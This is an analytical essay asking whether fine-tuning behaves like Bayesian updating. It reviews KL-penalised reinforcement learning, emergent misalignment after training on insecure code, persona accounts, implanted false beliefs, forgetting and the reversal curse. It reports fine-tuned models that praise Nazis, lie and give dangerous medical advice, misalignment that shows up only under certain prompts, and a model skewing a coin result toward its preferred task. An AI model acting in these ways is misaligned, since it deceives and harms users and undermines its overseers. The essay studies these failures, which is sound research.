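Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already had its main training. If this works like Bayesian updating, the original model supplies the prior and the new training data are the evidence. The formal results are about a distribution over the model's possible outputs. Most of the experiments bear on a different idea, that fine-tuning changes the model's prior, across all prompts, over hypotheses such as what kind of character is answering. Neither the formal results nor this idea requires a distribution over weights.

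### Reward as a likelihood

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer y, a scoring rule gives it a reward r(y), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Taken to its limit, this would put all the probability on the best-scoring answers. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀, and maximise

Σ p(y) × r(y) − b × KL(p, p₀)

Here KL(p, p₀) is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's answers, and b sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible model is

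p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that the quantity being maximised equals b log Z − b × KL(p, p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the penalty in the second disappears only when p = p*.

Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and b = 0.5. The second answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2) = 7.39, which gives 0.739. After rescaling, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The table compares this with two alternatives.

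| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | KL from the original | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(r/b) in place of the likelihood. We can interpret that term as the relative chance that a judge keeps each answer. If the judge keeps every copy of the second answer but only 13.5 percent of copies of the first, which is exp(−2), then 55 percent of the kept answers are the first and 45 percent are the second. The trained model therefore matches the original model conditional on the judge's approval.

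But calling the reward term a likelihood explains little by itself, because almost any change in a model's outputs fits the formula. If training had moved the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, we could say the evidence favoured the second answer by 21 to 1. The strength of the "evidence" also depends on b, which the developer chooses. The same reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 if b = 1 and by about 22,000 if b = 0.1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses the term "pseudo-likelihood", which seems more accurate.

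The Bayesian reading gives a reason for the penalty, which keeps the model's outputs varied and fluent. It explains less about the course of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

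The formula also treats each prompt separately. It gives the best distribution of answers to each prompt used in training, but doesn't specify how the model will answer other prompts.

### Insecure code and the character who writes it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of its answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

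Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code. In the second model's training data, users requested the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control became broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

Bayes' rule offers an explanation. Suppose an honest assistant writes insecure code by accident once in 100 requests, while a malicious one does so half the time. Each insecure answer then raises the odds of malice 50-fold, so four would raise them from one in a million to about 6 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both would supply it, so the odds stay the same.

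Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest statement of this account. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its main training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. The account also covers a model that learned archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

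The simple calculation implies that 6,000 training examples should have made malice practically certain, yet most answers remained harmless. A Bayesian can add a third character, who writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well. This character fits the training data as well as the malicious one does, so more insecure code doesn't change the odds between them. If the original model assigned the third character four times the probability of the malicious one, malice would end up with a probability of 20 percent. However, the only evidence for that ratio is the result itself.

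The third character leads to a further prediction. Ordinary helpful conversations are evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but not against one who is malicious only around code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. The curve-fitting description predicts much the same result, since the misbehaviour appears on inputs that resemble the training data.

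Marks and colleagues themselves consider it "somewhat too strong" to equate fine-tuning with conditioning on evidence. In one of their tests, a user's message said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a task it tends to prefer if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The message stopped before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the model before fine-tuning typically gave the two results about equal probability. Conditioning on evidence about the Assistant's character would not explain this change, because that character has no bearing on how a coin lands.

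### Looking for the character inside the network

If fine-tuning selects among existing characters, the original model should already represent them. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B by giving the model the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, then recording how its activity differed. The differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated fields, including code.

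Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing those directions from its activity. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the result does not show that the broad misbehaviour has a separate cause.

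The same study gives mixed evidence on whether the network responds to intent. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational request. A step on harmless chat pushed it further than differences in intent would suggest, because the direction of that step was more closely aligned with misaligned answers than the direction of the insecure-code step. After 375 steps, the judged rates of misaligned answers were 1.8 to 5.2 percent for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent for educational code, the reverse of the original result.

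Another finding fits the character account better. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields produced more broad misalignment than combining separately trained weight changes could explain. Bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount in one field, because it counts against the possibility that the character is bad at only one subject.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced features that control misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. The character account can explain this difference, because a story about a villain is no evidence that the Assistant is one. A rival explanation, that the difference is an effect of format,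 fits the result equally well.

### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the training prompts. The researchers recorded the original model's activity on each test prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts produced more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. We would expect the same pattern from a fitted curve, which changes most near the new data.

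The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Changing the format of the data also roughly halved misalignment across the models and datasets they tested. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as answers to coding requests without changing the advice.

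They also compared fine-tuned models with models they had simply told to act evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness, so fine-tuning does not seem to have the same effect as switching to a generally evil character. A Bayesian could again propose a character who is evil only in certain contexts, but with enough such characters, the account becomes hard to distinguish from a list of inputs and outputs.

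Distance can help predict where a change will spread, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice teaches a model something more general than bad medicine. Good medical advice is just as close to medical questions as bad advice is, and training on it doesn't make a model harmful.

Dubiński and colleagues found a result that is harder to explain with the character account. They trained GPT-4.1 to give answers matching Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler. They often did so after the training prompt, but some also did so after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Anyone who understood that instruction would treat it as evidence against the character, so the result is easier to explain if the network responds partly to words the two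 prompts share.

The control with educational requests had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test prompts mentioned preparing materials for a class, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. On the simple account, the innocent request should have removed any reason to infer malice.

Fine-tuning may also do more than change the probabilities of existing characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. Bayes' rule would not account for this damage, because it changes how probable each hypothesis is without making the hypotheses less distinct.

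### Answers the model does not believe

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training data contains no harmful content. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on slightly wrong answers to over 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones. The fine-tuned models stated wrong answers but still gave the true answer a higher probability when choosing from a list.

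Bayes' rule can explain this pattern. A statement that seems false may mean that the world is different from what one thought, or that the speaker is unreliable. The more certain the model is of the truth, the more a false answer counts against the speaker's honesty.

A second experiment tested this more directly by changing one fact at a time. The researchers had a model write two sets of training answers for each fact. For the first set, they instructed it to assert a false version of the fact. For the second, they gave it a coherent story in which the false version was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning. Models trained on the story answers were less misaligned for 11 of 12 facts, and a linear probe indicated that they also believed the true fact less. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that still believed the true fact more were more misaligned (correlation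 0.96, excluding one outlier).

This is better evidence for updating than the insecure-code result, because the models learned the same false fact in both versions and the character account predicts which version should do more harm. But the two versions also differed in wording, and the researchers did not alter the remaining belief directly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to an inconsistency between what the model states and what it represents. That explanation doesn't require the network to weigh hypotheses about a speaker.

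Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also tried to implant false facts, by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents per fact, mixed with ordinary web text. The models usually adopted plausible falsehoods, applied them in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science were harder to implant, as Bayes' rule would predict for hypotheses with a very low prior. But a model trained on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text. It is hard to explain both answers with a single posterior probability for the law.

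Dubiński and colleagues trained models on trivia answers that were openly labelled as wrong. The system prompt described the model as answering trivia incorrectly and handling everything else "truthfully and helpfully". A reader who accepted this description would have no reason to expect bad behaviour outside trivia. Yet with the same prompt in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 12 percent of unrelated questions after training on its own wrong answers, and about 22 percent after training on another model's. The label evidently did not confine the effect to trivia. The test measured misbehaviour, so it does not show whether the models came to believe the false answers.

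### The order of training

When data are exchangeable, a Bayesian reaches the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, but the result of gradient descent generally depends on the order. Networks trained on one task and then another often lose much of their ability at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. After 1,000 examples with a target of 1, the weight is almost exactly 1. One further example with a target of −1 moves it to 0. Given the same examples, a Bayesian estimating the average target, with a standard normal prior and noise of variance 1, would move only from 0.999 to 0.997 on the last one. The Bayesian moves less because they also keep track of how much evidence supports the estimate, which the weight does not store.

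Two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest how large the effect of order can be in language models. When they mixed insecure code with helpful chat, 22 percent of GPT-4o's answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, even though only a fifth of the data was insecure code. When they trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate under the same prompt was 0.41 percent. The experiments used different proportions of insecure code and helpful chat, so the comparison is rough, but a Bayesian who ignored order would have no reason to expect such a gap.

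The earlier training did leave a trace, since the original model's rate was zero. A Bayesian could reply, as with the coin flips and drifting numbers, that later examples deserve more weight, here because the Assistant's character may change over time. That assumption would need support other than the forgetting itself.

### Facts that work in one direction

Suppose we fine-tune a model on the sentence "Ana Pell wrote *The Glass Tide*". If the sentence is true, the answer to "Who wrote *The Glass Tide*?" is Ana Pell, so evidence for the sentence should also be evidence for that answer. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" failed to infer "B is A", which they called the reversal curse.

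The shorthand needs care, because swapping the two ends of a sentence can make it false. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a fair test as one that uses the correct inverse relation, such as "written by" for "wrote".

The curve-fitting description explains this straightforwardly, because next-token training on the sentence about Pell rewards the model for predicting the title from the name but never the name from the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. When that model is trained only on forward facts, the weights that would store the reverse facts are exactly zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

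Training methods that also predict earlier words from later ones can reduce the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested such methods on four sets of reversal questions. The models succeeded only when training required them to predict the first name in the fact. Probes and measurements of internal activity showed little sign of a single representation that works in both directions. The networks seemed to store the forward and reverse versions of the fact as separate entries.

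A Bayesian could reply that the model's hypotheses are about which words follow which, not about who wrote what. The failure then doesn't violate Bayes' rule, because a model can learn that a title often follows a name without learning what follows the title. But this reply makes the Bayesian description much less attractive, because a belief about who wrote a book should be available whether someone asks for the author or the book.
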